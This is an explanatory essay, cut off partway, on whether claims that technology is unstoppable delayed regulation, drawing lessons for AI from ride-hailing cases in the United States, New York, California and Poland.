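# Did claims of technological inevitability delay regulation? Ride-hailing, social media, cryptocurrency and the lessons for AI

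## What an inevitability claim is and how it could delay a law

An inevitability claim is a statement that a technology, or a firm's way of supplying it, will prevail whatever governments do. Companies, investors and commentators have made such claims about ride-hailing (booking a car and driver through a phone app), social media and cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin, and they now make them about artificial intelligence. Many governments took years to adopt rules that changed how ride-hailing, social media and cryptocurrency companies worked. Some critics think the claims contributed to the delay, but other causes are easy to find: the products were popular, the companies had money for lobbying, existing law left gaps, and many officials wanted the companies to do well.

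### What the claim may assert

Someone who says a technology can't be stopped may mean that it will exist, that people will adopt it, that one company's business model will win, or that rules against it can't work. A person can hold any one of these views and reject the rest.

*The future of AI is already written*, an essay by the AI start-up Mechanize, makes a very broad claim about which technologies will exist. It argues that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever choices people make, because physical constraints and economic incentives fix the path. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) quotes a claim about adoption from the head of global policy at Airbnb, whose website lets people rent their homes to travellers. He told a San Francisco news conference that more people would be sharing their homes tomorrow than today,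 and more again the day after. The paper also quotes a prediction about a single company, the ride-hailing firm Uber. A journalist wrote in 2016 that Uber had outgrown the stage at which regulators could have stopped it, so crackdowns would only "define the contours of Uber's dominance". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, describes a claim about rules, in which William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia suggested that nobody could limit AI technology that already exists.

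Speakers easily shift between these assertions, which matters because most regulation doesn't try to prevent a technology from existing. A city that requires background checks for drivers already assumes that people will summon cars by phone. To show that the city's rule is pointless, a company has to establish the assertion about rules, and evidence that people like the app doesn't establish it.

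Claims also differ in confidence. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, separate a strong form, in which a transformation of society by AI is certain, from a weak form, in which it is likely. Their example of the strong form is the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1983 that people could be surer of the coming "Singularity", a point at which accelerating technical progress remakes human life, than of the technical process that would bring it about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the weaker view, because the transformation depended on current trends continuing and superintelligent machines proving feasible, and nobody could guarantee either. Fisher and Severini argue that such disagreements depend largely on beliefs about how history works, such as what time frame to predict over and whether progress keeps its present course. Technical expertise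 alone doesn't settle them, so legislators have less reason to defer to an engineer's forecast about society than to the same engineer's account of how a chip works.

The argument for "permissionless innovation" is different from an inevitability claim. *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) traces the phrase to Google's Vinton Cerf. Supporters hold that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems later, unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. This advice may delay a law just as effectively, but a person can give it while fully believing that regulation would work.

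### Technological determinism

Inevitability claims draw on technological determinism, an older idea that technology develops by its own logic and society then changes to fit. Most historians of technology reject its strong form. MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, divide it into a theory about society and a theory about technology. They illustrate the first with the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup. Stirrups let a rider strike hard without falling off. Fighting that way required horses, armour and long training, and White argued that feudal society arose to pay for an elite of mounted warriors. But the stirrup brought no such transformation to Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. Among the Franks, other conditions mattered too, including a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth. A simple law of cause and effect can't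 explain why the stirrup's effects differed from place to place.

MacKenzie and Wajcman find the theory about technology less convincing. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its component parts exist, as the steamboat did once there were boats and steam engines. They pointed to the many inventions that several people had made independently. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that supposedly identical inventions often differ in important ways. They accept that new technology develops mostly through small modifications to existing technology, but point out that engineers choose which problems to work on and always have more than one way to build on what exists. Dotson adds that if everything feasible had to happen, the history of technology would not contain so many promising technologies that failed.

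None of this refutes any particular forecast, and some products are hard to suppress. MacKenzie and Wajcman say that determinism is partly true, since technologies do change how people live, and they leave room for a "soft" version in which technology is one influence among several. But the historians' work shows that the advance of technology is not enough to establish that a particular product must arrive in a particular form and under particular terms. Even if the steamboat was inevitable, Ogburn and Thomas's argument doesn't settle who may pilot one or how often its boiler must be inspected.

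### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments can also regulate late without believing that a technology is inevitable. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the main reason in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, governments could control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The technology is then entrenched, meaning that it has become hard to restrict for economic or political reasons.

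An official who waits for evidence may therefore be acting sensibly, though from outside the wait will look the same as one caused by an inevitability claim. The two differ in what the official does in the meantime. Genus and Stirling complain that writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect the remedies Collingridge proposed for it. He advised keeping several technical options open so that society doesn't come to depend on one, preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and managing entrenchment as it happens. For instance, a system built from many small units is easier to change than one with a few huge, specialised plants. He also thought that experience with similar past decisions could supply some of the missing knowledge. A government that follows this advice works to keep its power to act while it postpones a decision, which a government that thinks control is impossible has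 no reason to do.

### From claim to delay

Suppose a company tells legislators that nobody can stop its product. Those who believe it see a strict rule as wasted effort, so they postpone the matter or make only minor rules. Meanwhile, people start using the product and investors put money into it. The next proposed restriction then threatens a service that many voters rely on and a business that employs people. That makes it politically harder to pass, so the company's claim now looks correct, partly because officials acted on it.

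Dotson calls determinism a "governing mentality", a set of half-examined assumptions about what politics can deal with. In his account, it typically leads to a non-decision, in which nobody debates or votes on a restriction because it never seems a realistic option. In mid-twentieth-century America, for example, talk of "agribusiness" presented large-scale industrial agriculture as the next stage of development. Dotson argues that this rhetoric helped steer farm policy towards corporate subsidies and away from considering the downsides, though he calls it one factor and doesn't measure how much it contributed. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) similarly argues that treating AI as an unstoppable force narrows the range of policies people consider viable. Both works make it plausible that belief in inevitability delays regulation, but neither compares a government that believed the claim with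 one that didn't.

The claim can also speed up a product's growth. Fisher and Severini observe that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. An investor who thinks someone will dominate a new market has a reason to fund rapid expansion now, and that expansion makes the product harder to restrict.

### Growing "too big to ban"

Companies can also delay a law without persuading any official. The law professors Barry and Pollman use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for running a business whose plan depends on changing the law. Ordinary corporate lobbying mostly protects a business that is already legal and profitable. Car makers, for example, have fought fuel-efficiency rules for decades, but no car company was founded on a plan to repeal them. Tesla, by contrast, decided from the beginning that it had to sell its electric cars directly to customers, which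 many American states prohibited, so its plan depended on changing the law.

Barry and Pollman describe three newer tactics. First, a company enters a market where the law is unclear, or where its lawyers can argue that it is unclear because legislators wrote the old rules without smartphone apps in mind. Second, it grows as fast as it can, often by selling below cost, to become "too big to ban" before regulators respond. The fantasy-sports companies FanDuel and DraftKings, for example, paid out large shares of their entry fees as prizes and spent millions on television advertising. Third, it turns its customers into campaigners. When New York's attorney general declared fantasy-sports contests run by the two companies illegal in 2015, DraftKings responded by citing "our over half a million customers in New York State". In San Francisco, Airbnb spent $8.4 million to defeat a ballot measure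 limiting short-term rentals, and more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on about 285,000 doors.

Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit, argued that a company like Airbnb, moving "at internet speed", will probably establish itself before governments can regulate it. As Barry and Pollman quote him, existing businesses need time to react, and governments must then debate, draft, amend, pass and enforce a rule. His argument is a serious difficulty for anyone who blames inevitability claims for the delay. Legislatures are slow anyway, so if he is right, a company could establish itself before the law took effect without saying anything about the future.

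The strategy sometimes fails. Napster, a music-sharing service, declared bankruptcy after it stopped trying to comply with a court injunction, and the internet-television company Aereo was in bankruptcy by 2014. ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on a marijuana-legalisation measure that would have given its backers the exclusive right to grow the recreational crop, and lost. In the published version of their article, Pollman and Barry (2017) conclude that the strategy favours well-funded start-ups with mass appeal, especially when they challenge state and local laws through politics instead of the courts. Napster's failure fits that pattern, because the judge deciding on the injunction did not need music fans' votes in the way a city councillor needs the votes of Airbnb hosts.

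### Platform power

In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, the political scientists Culpepper and Thelen (2019) explain why this kind of popularity gives a company so much political influence. Scholars of business usually distinguish influence through lobbying and donations from influence through the threat of moving jobs and investment elsewhere. Culpepper and Thelen add platform power, the political strength a firm draws from users who would resent losing its service. Large companies that people use every day to get goods, services or information have this power. Consumers both love Amazon and depend on it, whereas they depended on U.S. Steel without loving it and love Lego but could live without it. A politician who expects users to object to a restriction may drop the idea before any company lobbies against it.

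Culpepper and Thelen have good evidence of consumers' affection for platform companies. In a 2018 ranking of global brands by the polling firm YouGov, platform companies took five of the top six places. In a Pew survey the same year, 56% of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online even if that limited freedom of information, while only 39% wanted the government to do it. The survey is limited evidence of attitudes to regulation in general, since people can distrust government control of speech and still want strict rules on privacy or labour. Popularity among consumers is also only indirect evidence of what politicians think. Culpepper and Thelen call their article primarily conceptual and say that platform power is too recent for systematic testing.

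They expect it to break down when an event sets the company's interests against its users', or when an issue leads people to think as citizens first and consumers second. They also expect independent regulators and courts to be harder to sway than elected politicians. Culpepper gives two cases in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Why governments fear regulating technology companies*. Danish campaigners turned the public against Uber by presenting it as a threat to the taxes that fund the welfare state. In India, Facebook campaigned publicly for Free Basics, an app that gave free access to selected websites, but lost when the regulator sided with the principle of treating all internet traffic equally.

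Platform power and inevitability claims can both delay a law, but probably at different times. In its first months, a company does not yet have many loyal users to mobilise, so fear of those users can hardly explain why legislators fail to act. Belief that the technology is inevitable could explain it, and so could ignorance of the technology's effects, which Collingridge described. Once millions of people use the product, legislators have good reason to hesitate whether or not they believe the claim.

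### Constraining and accommodating rules

The number of years until the first law is a poor measure of delay, because many early laws suit the companies. A constraining rule is binding and makes firms change how they operate. An accommodating rule is also binding, but it mainly legalises what firms already do. Under pressure in several states, FanDuel and DraftKings sought out legislators and offered to accept consumer protections, such as age checks, in a form that would let them keep operating and growing. A state that agreed could have passed a fantasy-sports law within months without changing the business much.

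Such a law can deepen entrenchment by removing legal doubt that might have deterred investors and by letting the company tell later critics that the state already regulates it. A single statute can also constrain firms on insurance, for example, while accommodating them on licences, so it makes sense to classify provisions separately. Enforcement matters as much as the text because, as Barry and Pollman point out, a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a law is worth as much to a company as repeal.

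Delay here means the extra time a government takes to adopt, bring into effect or enforce a constraining rule, compared with a similar place or an earlier proposal. The comparison is essential because four years may be slow for a city licensing cars but quick for a national parliament writing a financial code.

### Four tests

To blame a late law on inevitability claims, one has to show that firms made the claims (use), that officials repeated them as a reason to wait (uptake), that constraining rules came late (timing), and that the claims explain the delay better than any other cause does (attribution).

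Use is usually the easiest to establish. Testimony, advertisements, letters to regulators or internal messages are enough if they date from before the decision and assert at least one of the four things an inevitability claim may assert. A case fails this test if the company argued only that a rule would be expensive or unfair, or if journalists called the product unstoppable while the company itself just asked for a licence.

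The best evidence of uptake is an official giving the claim as a reason not to act. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal treated AI's advance as unstoppable and concluded that attempts to pause or curb it were unfeasible. *Regulating AI* (2026) supplies weaker evidence. It finds that reports by committees in US states often presented AI as unavoidable and hardly mentioned slowing or refusing it, but a report can omit an option for many reasons. It counts against uptake if officials explain the delay by a lack of evidence, a pending court case or the wishes of their voters. Public reasons can mislead in either direction, since a politician who is afraid of an app's users may prefer to say that nothing can be done. Private correspondence, where it exists, is therefore better evidence than speeches.

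Showing that a law was delayed requires a comparison, either with a similar city or country that constrained the same product sooner or with an earlier bill that would have constrained it but failed. The claim of delay fails if the government acted about as fast as its peers, or as fast as it normally does on comparable matters. A government that passed an early law accommodating the product can still have delayed constraining it.

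Attributing a delay to the claim is by far the hardest part. Popularity, lobbying money, gaps or immunities in existing law, sympathetic officials and ignorance of the harms can each delay a rule, and they often accompany the claim. The most persuasive evidence would be two governments that faced the same company, with similar laws and numbers of users, where the one whose officials accepted the claim waited and the other acted. A single government that stopped believing the claim and regulated soon afterwards, with nothing else having changed, would be nearly as persuasive. The explanation is weaker if rules came equally late where nobody had called the product unstoppable. It is also weaker if officials in both the slow place and the fast place believed the same claim, because something else must then explain the difference.

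## Ride-hailing in the United States: early laws that suited the companies, and New York's two attempts at a cap

American governments legislated on ride-hailing quickly. California adopted statewide rules in September 2013, fifteen months after Lyft began connecting passengers with people driving their own cars, and by mid-2017 almost every state had passed a law. But most of these laws accommodated the companies, and many stopped cities from adopting anything stricter.

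### From launch to California's rules

Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab, an app for booking licensed limousines. City and state regulators soon ordered it to stop. Travis Kalanick, who became its chief executive, later told the journalist Andy Kessler, in an interview quoted by Econlib (2013), that his lawyers thought the service was legal, so the company kept operating and took its case to the public through Twitter and email. He treated the cease-and-desist order as an opinion that Uber disagreed with. He said the only way to settle the disagreement was for the regulators to take Uber to court, and "we never went to court".

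A bigger legal problem arose in June 2012, when Lyft and a smaller company, Sidecar, launched apps that let people without commercial licences carry passengers in their own cars. Uber soon did the same through a cheaper service called UberX. Most big American cities issued a fixed number of taxi permits, known as medallions, and set the fares. A New York medallion was worth about $1.3 million in 2014, according to *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018). The ride-hailing companies argued that taxi rules didn't apply to them because they were software firms.

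California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses limousines, first fined Uber, Lyft and Sidecar $20,000 each. Within months it reached temporary agreements that let Uber and Lyft operate while it wrote new rules. Its decision of September 2013 created a legal category for these firms, the "transportation network company", which most other states later copied. Each company had to hold a state permit, check its drivers' criminal records, have their cars inspected and carry at least $1 million of insurance for incidents during a trip. The commission did not limit the number of cars, let the companies set their own fares and allowed people to drive on an ordinary licence. Restrictions on all three made taxis scarce and expensive, and freedom from them allowed the new services to grow as they did.

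A death on New Year's Eve 2013 exposed a gap in the insurance rule. An UberX driver in San Francisco struck and killed a six-year-old girl while he had the app open but no passenger in the car, and Uber denied liability. In 2014 California's legislature required cover from the moment a driver opens the app. This rule constrained the companies, and it was adopted within a year of the death that prompted it. The death itself helped bring the rule about, as did the narrowness of the fix and pressure from insurers, who had money at stake and wanted to settle when cover had to begin.

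Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, describe a two-step pattern behind such outcomes. First, a new company successfully disregards the existing rules, which taxi drivers must still obey. Then governments write rules for the newcomer, creating a dual system in which two businesses selling much the same ride are subject to different laws. Painter (2020), in *Curb-sided*, a dissertation on Chicago, St. Louis and Austin, likewise finds that most local governments ended up with strict rules for taxis and lax ones for ride-hailing.

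Collier, Dubal and Carter call the second step "challenger capture", in which the newcomer largely got the rules it wanted. In the usual theory of regulatory capture, an established industry gains control of the agency that is supposed to oversee it and uses the rules to keep competitors out. Customers and drivers took part in large numbers but had no organisation of their own, so Uber acted as their representative and mobilised them to push for outcomes it found acceptable.

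Delay in regulating ride-hailing can include the time before a new law passed, when officials didn't enforce the old rules, or tried to and failed. Even places that passed a law promptly had such a period. The companies gained most of their early customers during it, so they were already entrenched when legislatures took up the subject.

### State law over city rules

Colorado passed the first state ride-hailing statute in 2014, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*. By August 2016, 34 states had passed one, and by June 2017 the institute counted 48 states and the District of Columbia. Thelen cites a finding by Collier and her colleagues that most of the bills won over 70% of the vote in both parties.

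The institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017) counted 45 states with ride-hailing legislation in May 2017. Six of them, including Texas, had dealt only with insurance. The other 39 had adopted fuller frameworks, which often overrode local rules, a practice lawyers call preemption. Mobility Lab cites an August 2017 count of 33 states that explicitly preempted local regulation of ride-hailing and seven that did so in part. About a year later Racabi, in *State TNC and MC Legislation*, counted 42.

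In most places, preemption took away powers that cities had used, or might have used, to constrain the companies, but it didn't always weaken regulation. Illinois let its cities regulate more strictly than the state but not more leniently. Some states, including New York, exempted their largest cities. Racabi also found a few states where a city could ban the companies but couldn't regulate them in any other way.

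In state capitals the companies complained of a "patchwork" of local rules. *Uber State Interference* (2018), a report by the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for low-paid workers, calls this argument misleading. The complaint had some basis, since trips cross city boundaries and 20 Texas cities adopted their own rules between 2014 and 2016. But a state can also end a patchwork by applying its strictest city's standard everywhere, so the argument supports a single rule but not any particular level of strictness.

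Austin is the clearest example of how preemption worked. In December 2015 its council voted to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace the ordinance with one they preferred, and lost in May 2016 by about 56% to 44%. They then stopped serving the city. A year later the Texas legislature passed HB 100, which nullified all local ride-hailing rules in the state, and both companies came back.

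Platform power doesn't explain this very well. Austin's residents had used the apps for about two years and heard an expensive campaign, but they still kept the stricter rule. The companies won by moving the decision to a body that Austin's voters didn't control. When one level of government was hostile, they looked for support at another. Painter calls this tactic "venue shopping" and argues that it gave ride-hailing firms an advantage over taxi owners, whose influence was mostly local.

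In Oregon, a bill to legalise ride-hailing statewide would have overridden the rules of Portland, the state's largest city. While the bill was pending, it emerged that Uber had used software to evade enforcement by showing regulators "ghost cars" that didn't exist and cancelling their rides. Portland opened an investigation, and Mobility Lab reports that the revelation effectively killed the bill.

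### What the companies argued

Thelen collected newspaper coverage of Uber's regulatory conflicts, including 358 articles from three American papers with national reach. She found that the company presented the conflict as "innovation" and "choice" against "stifling regulation", and challenged politicians to pick a side. Policymakers in both parties tried hard not to seem hostile to technology. National Republicans praised Uber as a champion of free markets, while Democrats, thinking of younger voters, praised it as urban and progressive. Safety tended to count against Uber in other countries, but in the United States it sometimes counted in the company's favour, because some articles credited Uber with keeping drunk drivers off the road.

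In Boston the most effective argument was about the regulators themselves. Adler (2021), in *Framing disruption*, studied media coverage of the city's debate and interviewed people involved in it. She separates arguments about the ride-for-hire business, such as whether it was safe or fair, from "meta-frames", which shift attention to regulation itself. The central meta-frame drew on capture theory, claiming that the existing rules were suspect because they served the taxi industry. Officials adopted this argument and used it to distinguish illegitimate regulation, which protected taxi owners, from the legitimate kind they wished to keep. This let them defend regulation in general while they deregulated.

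The accusation was plausible, which is partly why it worked. A city that limits the number of taxis for decades, while permits rise to more than a million dollars each, is protecting the permit owners' investment. Techdirt's *Uber's CEO* (2013) reports that Kalanick regarded the rules as protectionism for older industries, and many economists had already said much the same about medallions. If Collier, Dubal and Carter are right, though, officials in many places freed themselves from the taxi industry's influence but were then captured by the ride-hailing companies.

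Occhiuto (2022), in *Enabling disruptive innovations*, gives the officials a more active part. He conducted 142 interviews about the taxi markets of New York, Chicago and San Francisco between 2010 and 2014, and observed the markets first-hand. In all three cities, regulators began by "blocking" Uber, or trying to stop it from entering or operating. They later switched to "incorporating", or changing the rules or their meaning to fit what the company did.

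They did so in different ways. In San Francisco, the state's utilities commission used the ambiguity of app-based dispatch to claim authority that the hostile city taxi regulator would otherwise have had. In Chicago, the city's lawmakers bypassed a hostile department and wrote a new ordinance for it to carry out. New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission was more sympathetic and didn't change its code. It decided that Uber's cars could operate under the existing rules for "black cars", which customers book in advance. Those rules were far stricter than the new rules in San Francisco or Chicago.

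Occhiuto (2025), in *Regulators can determine the degree of disruption*, argues that blocking failed because Uber had enough investment to ignore the orders and keep recruiting drivers and passengers. Once it had plenty of both, elected officials worried about re-election and regulators about their reputations, so neither group wanted to be seen stifling a popular new product.

The companies told officials that restricting ride-hailing would be harmful, unpopular or corrupt, and seldom needed to add that it was impossible. None of these arguments is an inevitability claim. A company that complains that regulation stifles innovation accepts that regulation can do so, and one that thought taxi rules were futile would have had no reason to call them protectionist.

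### New York tries twice

New York offers an unusually good comparison because the same mayor proposed similar restrictions on the same companies twice, three years apart. In the summer of 2015, Bill de Blasio's administration planned to limit the growth of ride-hailing companies to 1% a year. *How Uber Took Manhattan* (Kellogg Insight, 2017), which includes the account of Bradley Tusk, a political consultant who advised Uber, describes the cap as a concession to taxi companies. Uber ran television advertisements against the plan and added a "De Blasio" option to its app, which displayed 25-minute waits to illustrate service under the cap and let users send the city a protest by pressing a button. The administration dropped the plan in July. A city study published the following January attributed Manhattan's slowing traffic mainly to deliveries, construction and population growth, and the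 mayor didn't revive the cap then.

In August 2018 the city council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing most new for-hire vehicle licences for a year, with an exception for wheelchair-accessible cars. It also told the Taxi and Limousine Commission to set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers. Uber again warned that passengers would face longer waits, especially outside Manhattan. The city later extended the freeze.

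Ride-hailing's growth between the two attempts created opponents as well as supporters. The number of for-hire vehicles in the city rose from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000 in 2018, which meant many more drivers and presumably more devoted passengers. By a simple account of entrenchment, this should have made the second attempt harder. But the value of a medallion also fell from $1.3 million to about $250,000 in two years, by Thelen's figures, which ruined owner-drivers who had borrowed to buy one. A series of suicides by taxi and livery drivers in 2018 brought their debts to public attention. Ride-hailing drivers had grievances too, mainly because Uber kept cutting fares. More than a thousand had protested in New York in autumn 2014, and by 2018 several organisations represented them.

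One of these organisations, the Independent Drivers Guild, was created through an agreement between Uber and a machinists' union. Uber recognised the guild and agreed to discuss grievances and benefits with it, and the guild agreed not to challenge the drivers' status as independent contractors. The guild still campaigned for minimum pay. In 2015 Uber could plausibly claim that a cap would hurt drivers, but by 2018 a cap meant less competition for drivers who already had licences, and it came with a pay rise.

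*The politics of platform capitalism* (Seidl, 2022) uses the New York case to study how, when and why governments regulate platform companies. Its method, discourse network analysis, maps who agrees with whom in a public debate. A researcher records each statement, usually from newspaper articles, in which a person or organisation accepts or rejects a particular argument, such as "a cap would reduce congestion". Two participants are linked if they take the same position on an argument, and the link grows stronger with each further position they share. Groups with many links among themselves are called discourse coalitions, even if their members have never met.

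This method suits New York because the companies, the mayor and the basic proposal stayed the same while the debate changed. By comparing the maps for two periods, a researcher can see whether the mayor gained allies or Uber lost them, and which arguments brought allies together. The method is limited as evidence of motive because it records what people said in public. A council member who repeats that a cap would help struggling drivers may believe it, or may have noticed that opposing Uber had become safe. It is also hard to separate an argument's effect from the effect of the events behind it. For example, the argument that drivers were suffering became more persuasive in 2018 partly because their hardship had increased.

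The city's older rules also mattered. New York had required Uber's drivers and cars to hold city licences from the beginning, so it could count the cars and freeze their number by issuing no more licences. San Francisco, where the state commission had taken charge and set no limit, couldn't do the same. Valdez (2022), in *The politics of Uber*, uses New York and two other cities to test the common view that platform firms win regulatory battles. She finds that the firms often adapted to local rules while continuing to challenge them, which she calls "contentious compliance". Their power comes from their position as intermediaries between many groups, and existing regulation affects how much power they have.

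A change of belief about inevitability seems unlikely to explain why the cap failed in 2015 and passed in 2018. De Blasio's administration proposed the first cap because it thought a cap would work, and withdrew it after a political defeat. Nothing suggests that he concluded in 2015 that ride-hailing was beyond control and changed his mind by 2018. Uber caused the three-year delay by convincing people that the cap would be bad for them, and the city's own traffic study then weakened the case for trying again.

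### Are drivers employees?

The longest delay concerned labour law. American employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime pay and unemployment insurance, and they can form a union. Independent contractors generally have none of these rights. Uber called its drivers contractors from the start, arguing that they chose their own hours and that the company only supplied software. But Uber set the fares, changed them without notice and could remove drivers whose ratings fell too low.

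Early ride-hailing laws mostly either ignored drivers' employment status or settled it as the companies wished. Racabi found that 32 states had addressed the issue by about 2018, usually in ways that reinforced drivers' position as contractors. Under Utah's statute, a driver is a contractor and not an employee. North Carolina's creates a presumption to the same effect, which a driver can try to rebut in court. Seven states also passed broader laws in 2017 and 2018 that took workers on other kinds of platform outside state employment rules. Besides legalising an existing business, these statutes settled an open legal question in the companies' favour before most courts had ruled on it.

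Drivers' allies meanwhile disagreed about what to ask for. *Tech Drift & Powerlessness* (Racabi, 2022) argues that when new technology makes an old law ineffective, it also divides the people whom the law used to protect. Some labour organisations insisted that drivers were already employees and went to court. Others accepted contractor status and sought collective bargaining rights from legislatures, as the Teamsters union did in Seattle. Seattle's council granted those rights, but opponents delayed the law with lawsuits. By 2017, lawyers had filed dozens of class actions across the country over drivers' status, and none had reached trial.

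In 2018 California's supreme court ruled, in a case about a delivery company called Dynamex, that a worker counts as an employee unless the business can prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside the usual course of its business, and is customarily engaged in an independent trade of the same kind. The state wrote this test into statute in 2019 with Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), which took effect in January 2020. The second condition was the difficult one for Uber, because its business seemed to most people to be driving passengers. Uber replied that its business was running a technology platform, much as it had told taxi regulators in 2012.

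The companies didn't reclassify their drivers. The state sued, and in August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to comply. Both said they would have to suspend service in California, and hours before the deadline an appeals court let them continue while it considered the case. By then they had a ballot measure, Proposition 22, ready for the November election. It classified app-based drivers as contractors and gave them some benefits in return, including guaranteed earnings of 120% of the minimum wage and, for those who drove enough hours, money towards health insurance. The earnings guarantee covers only the time from accepting a trip to finishing it, so a driver waiting for a request earns nothing. The measure also overrides local regulation, as Ballotpedia's *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments* notes, and the legislature can amend it only by a seven-eighths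 majority.

Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies spent over $200 million on the campaign for Proposition 22, about ten times as much as their opponents, and it passed with almost 59% of the vote. The money surely helped, though spending had not won the companies the Austin referendum. They also had a better offer this time, because voters could keep a service they liked and believe that drivers would get something too.

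A trial judge found Proposition 22 unconstitutional in 2021, an appeals court largely reversed that ruling in 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024. In October 2025 the state gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise and bargain collectively while remaining contractors. Seattle had tried to give its drivers similar rights ten years earlier. The California law was part of a deal in which legislators also reduced an insurance requirement that the companies had long wanted to cut.

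### Did anyone say it was inevitable?

Executives did predict that ride-hailing would change the world. In 2016 John Zimmer, Lyft's president, forecast that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. That did not happen. At the TED conference that year, an interviewer asked Kalanick how Uber could do right by its drivers while developing driverless cars. He replied that the change would take a long time and, in Fortune's (2016) paraphrase, that ignoring the inevitable would be naïve. Both statements were about what people would adopt or engineers would build, not about whether a city could require fingerprints or limit the number of cars.

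Executives sounded less certain of winning when they spoke about politics. *Disrupting Democracy* (2016), a critical report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, quotes Kalanick describing a political campaign in which "the candidate is Uber". Uber campaigned like a candidate who could lose, hiring lobbyists and advertising on television. Its chief adviser took a softer line, telling ProMarket that Uber was "an additive company" more than a disruptive one. The boldest forecast came from a journalist, whose New Republic article *Uber's Travis Kalanick Fights off Startups Playing His Own Game* predicted that the regulatory fights would fade as local governments "cave to citizen pressure".

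The threats to leave Austin and California support the same conclusion. A company that says it will withdraw if a rule takes effect is telling officials that the rule would constrain it. The company may be bluffing (California never found out), but the threat works only on people who believe the government has a real choice.

It is harder to judge how far officials accepted claims of inevitability, because they did absorb some of the companies' language. Dissent's *When Uber Came to Town*, about Washington, D.C., quotes a local policymaker who complained that Uber had made the administration "look like we were dinosaurs". The insult hints at inevitability, because dinosaurs died out, and it affected officials, most of whom were nervous about crossing the companies. But the same policymaker accepted only that the old rules might have to adapt, and he called the technology industry's demand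 to throw them all out "insane". He feared the political consequences of looking outdated, but he still thought that regulation could work.

Someone who believes a change is inevitable may want regulation more. In Baltimore, Racabi followed a driver he calls José, who was convinced that automation would take his job. José founded a drivers' association and proposed that Uber pay perhaps five cents a mile into a pension fund, so that drivers would have something to fall back on. The association never grew large enough to get it. José's forecast was at least as deterministic as anything Kalanick said at TED, and it led him to demand protection early.

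The timing of regulation varied by subject. Many places required insurance and background checks within a year or two. New York limited the number of cars in 2018, three years after it first tried, and most cities never did. California gave drivers employee status nine years after Uber's launch, though only on paper and for less than a year. Rules that threatened to raise the companies' costs or limit their growth took longest, and the companies fought those hardest. If officials had held back because they thought ride-hailing was unstoppable, the delays should have been more similar across subjects, since that belief would have discouraged a fingerprint rule about as much as a cap.

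## Ride-hailing in Europe: delay in Poland, refusal in Germany, compromise in Sweden

Uber brought much the same app and strategy to every European country it entered, but governments reacted very differently. In Germany, taxi firms and courts stopped its cheapest service within months. In Poland, the company operated for about six years before complying with a law written with Uber in mind. These differences make Europe more useful for comparison than the United States, where most states passed similar laws that suited the companies.

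Most of the disputes were over Uber's service with unlicensed drivers, which Americans knew as UberX. In much of Western Europe, Uber called this service UberPop and used the name UberX for a service with licensed drivers.

### Six years in Poland

Late regulation is often explained by technology moving faster than law. In *Stalling the State*, Mazur and Serafin (2022) argue that in Poland, Uber and its allies in government also slowed the law down. They define stalling as action by a firm or its allies in government that slows the making or enforcement of rules. Their argument fills a gap in the theory of platform power. That power depends on devoted users, and stalling gives a new company time to win them.

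Mazur and Serafin used process tracing, a step-by-step reconstruction of events, to study the Polish case. They drew on court judgments, parliamentary debates, press reports and posts in drivers' Facebook groups. Between November 2016 and June 2017, they also watched trials of Uber drivers in Cracow and interviewed a city official, the drivers' lawyer and taxi drivers who had come to observe. The courtroom visits were important because judgments often don't explain why a case took so long. The study's main limit is that Mazur and Serafin, aiming to build a theory, chose a country where Uber had grown rapidly, so their evidence can explain how a delay came about but not how often the same tactics fail.

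They describe five tactics. One, which they call "reinventing classifications", was to dispute what kind of company Uber was. Polish law regulated drivers and had no category for a firm that only connected them with passengers. Uber registered its main business as online advertising sales, then changed it to business consulting a couple of weeks later. The infrastructure ministry, the road transport inspectorate and Cracow's regulators all considered Uber a passenger transport company. But the competition office praised Uber in April 2016 and saw no need to intervene, and the finance ministry cited that opinion when it argued for looser rules.

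Uber also took up enforcement officials' time. In 2016 Cracow's officials began ordering rides undercover and fining the drivers. Uber deactivated the officials' apps and restricted their credit cards, so their small agency had to keep getting new ones. Uber then filed public information requests for the names of the officials who had taken the rides and their card numbers. National labour inspectors had trouble with the brokers who recruited and paid many of the drivers. Inspectors would arrive to find that a broker's headquarters weren't at the stated address, or that the broker no longer employed anyone.

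In court, Uber tried to drag out each case. It advised drivers to refuse their fines, which forced the authorities to prosecute, and paid for lawyers even though it was not a party to the trials. In the hearings that Mazur and Serafin watched, these lawyers would ask the court to find out from Uber Poland whether the driver had really received the fare. The court would adjourn for several weeks to await an answer, and Uber Poland would reply that it was just an advertising company. One judge refused the request, saying that its only aim was to prolong the trial. Drivers who lost then appealed.

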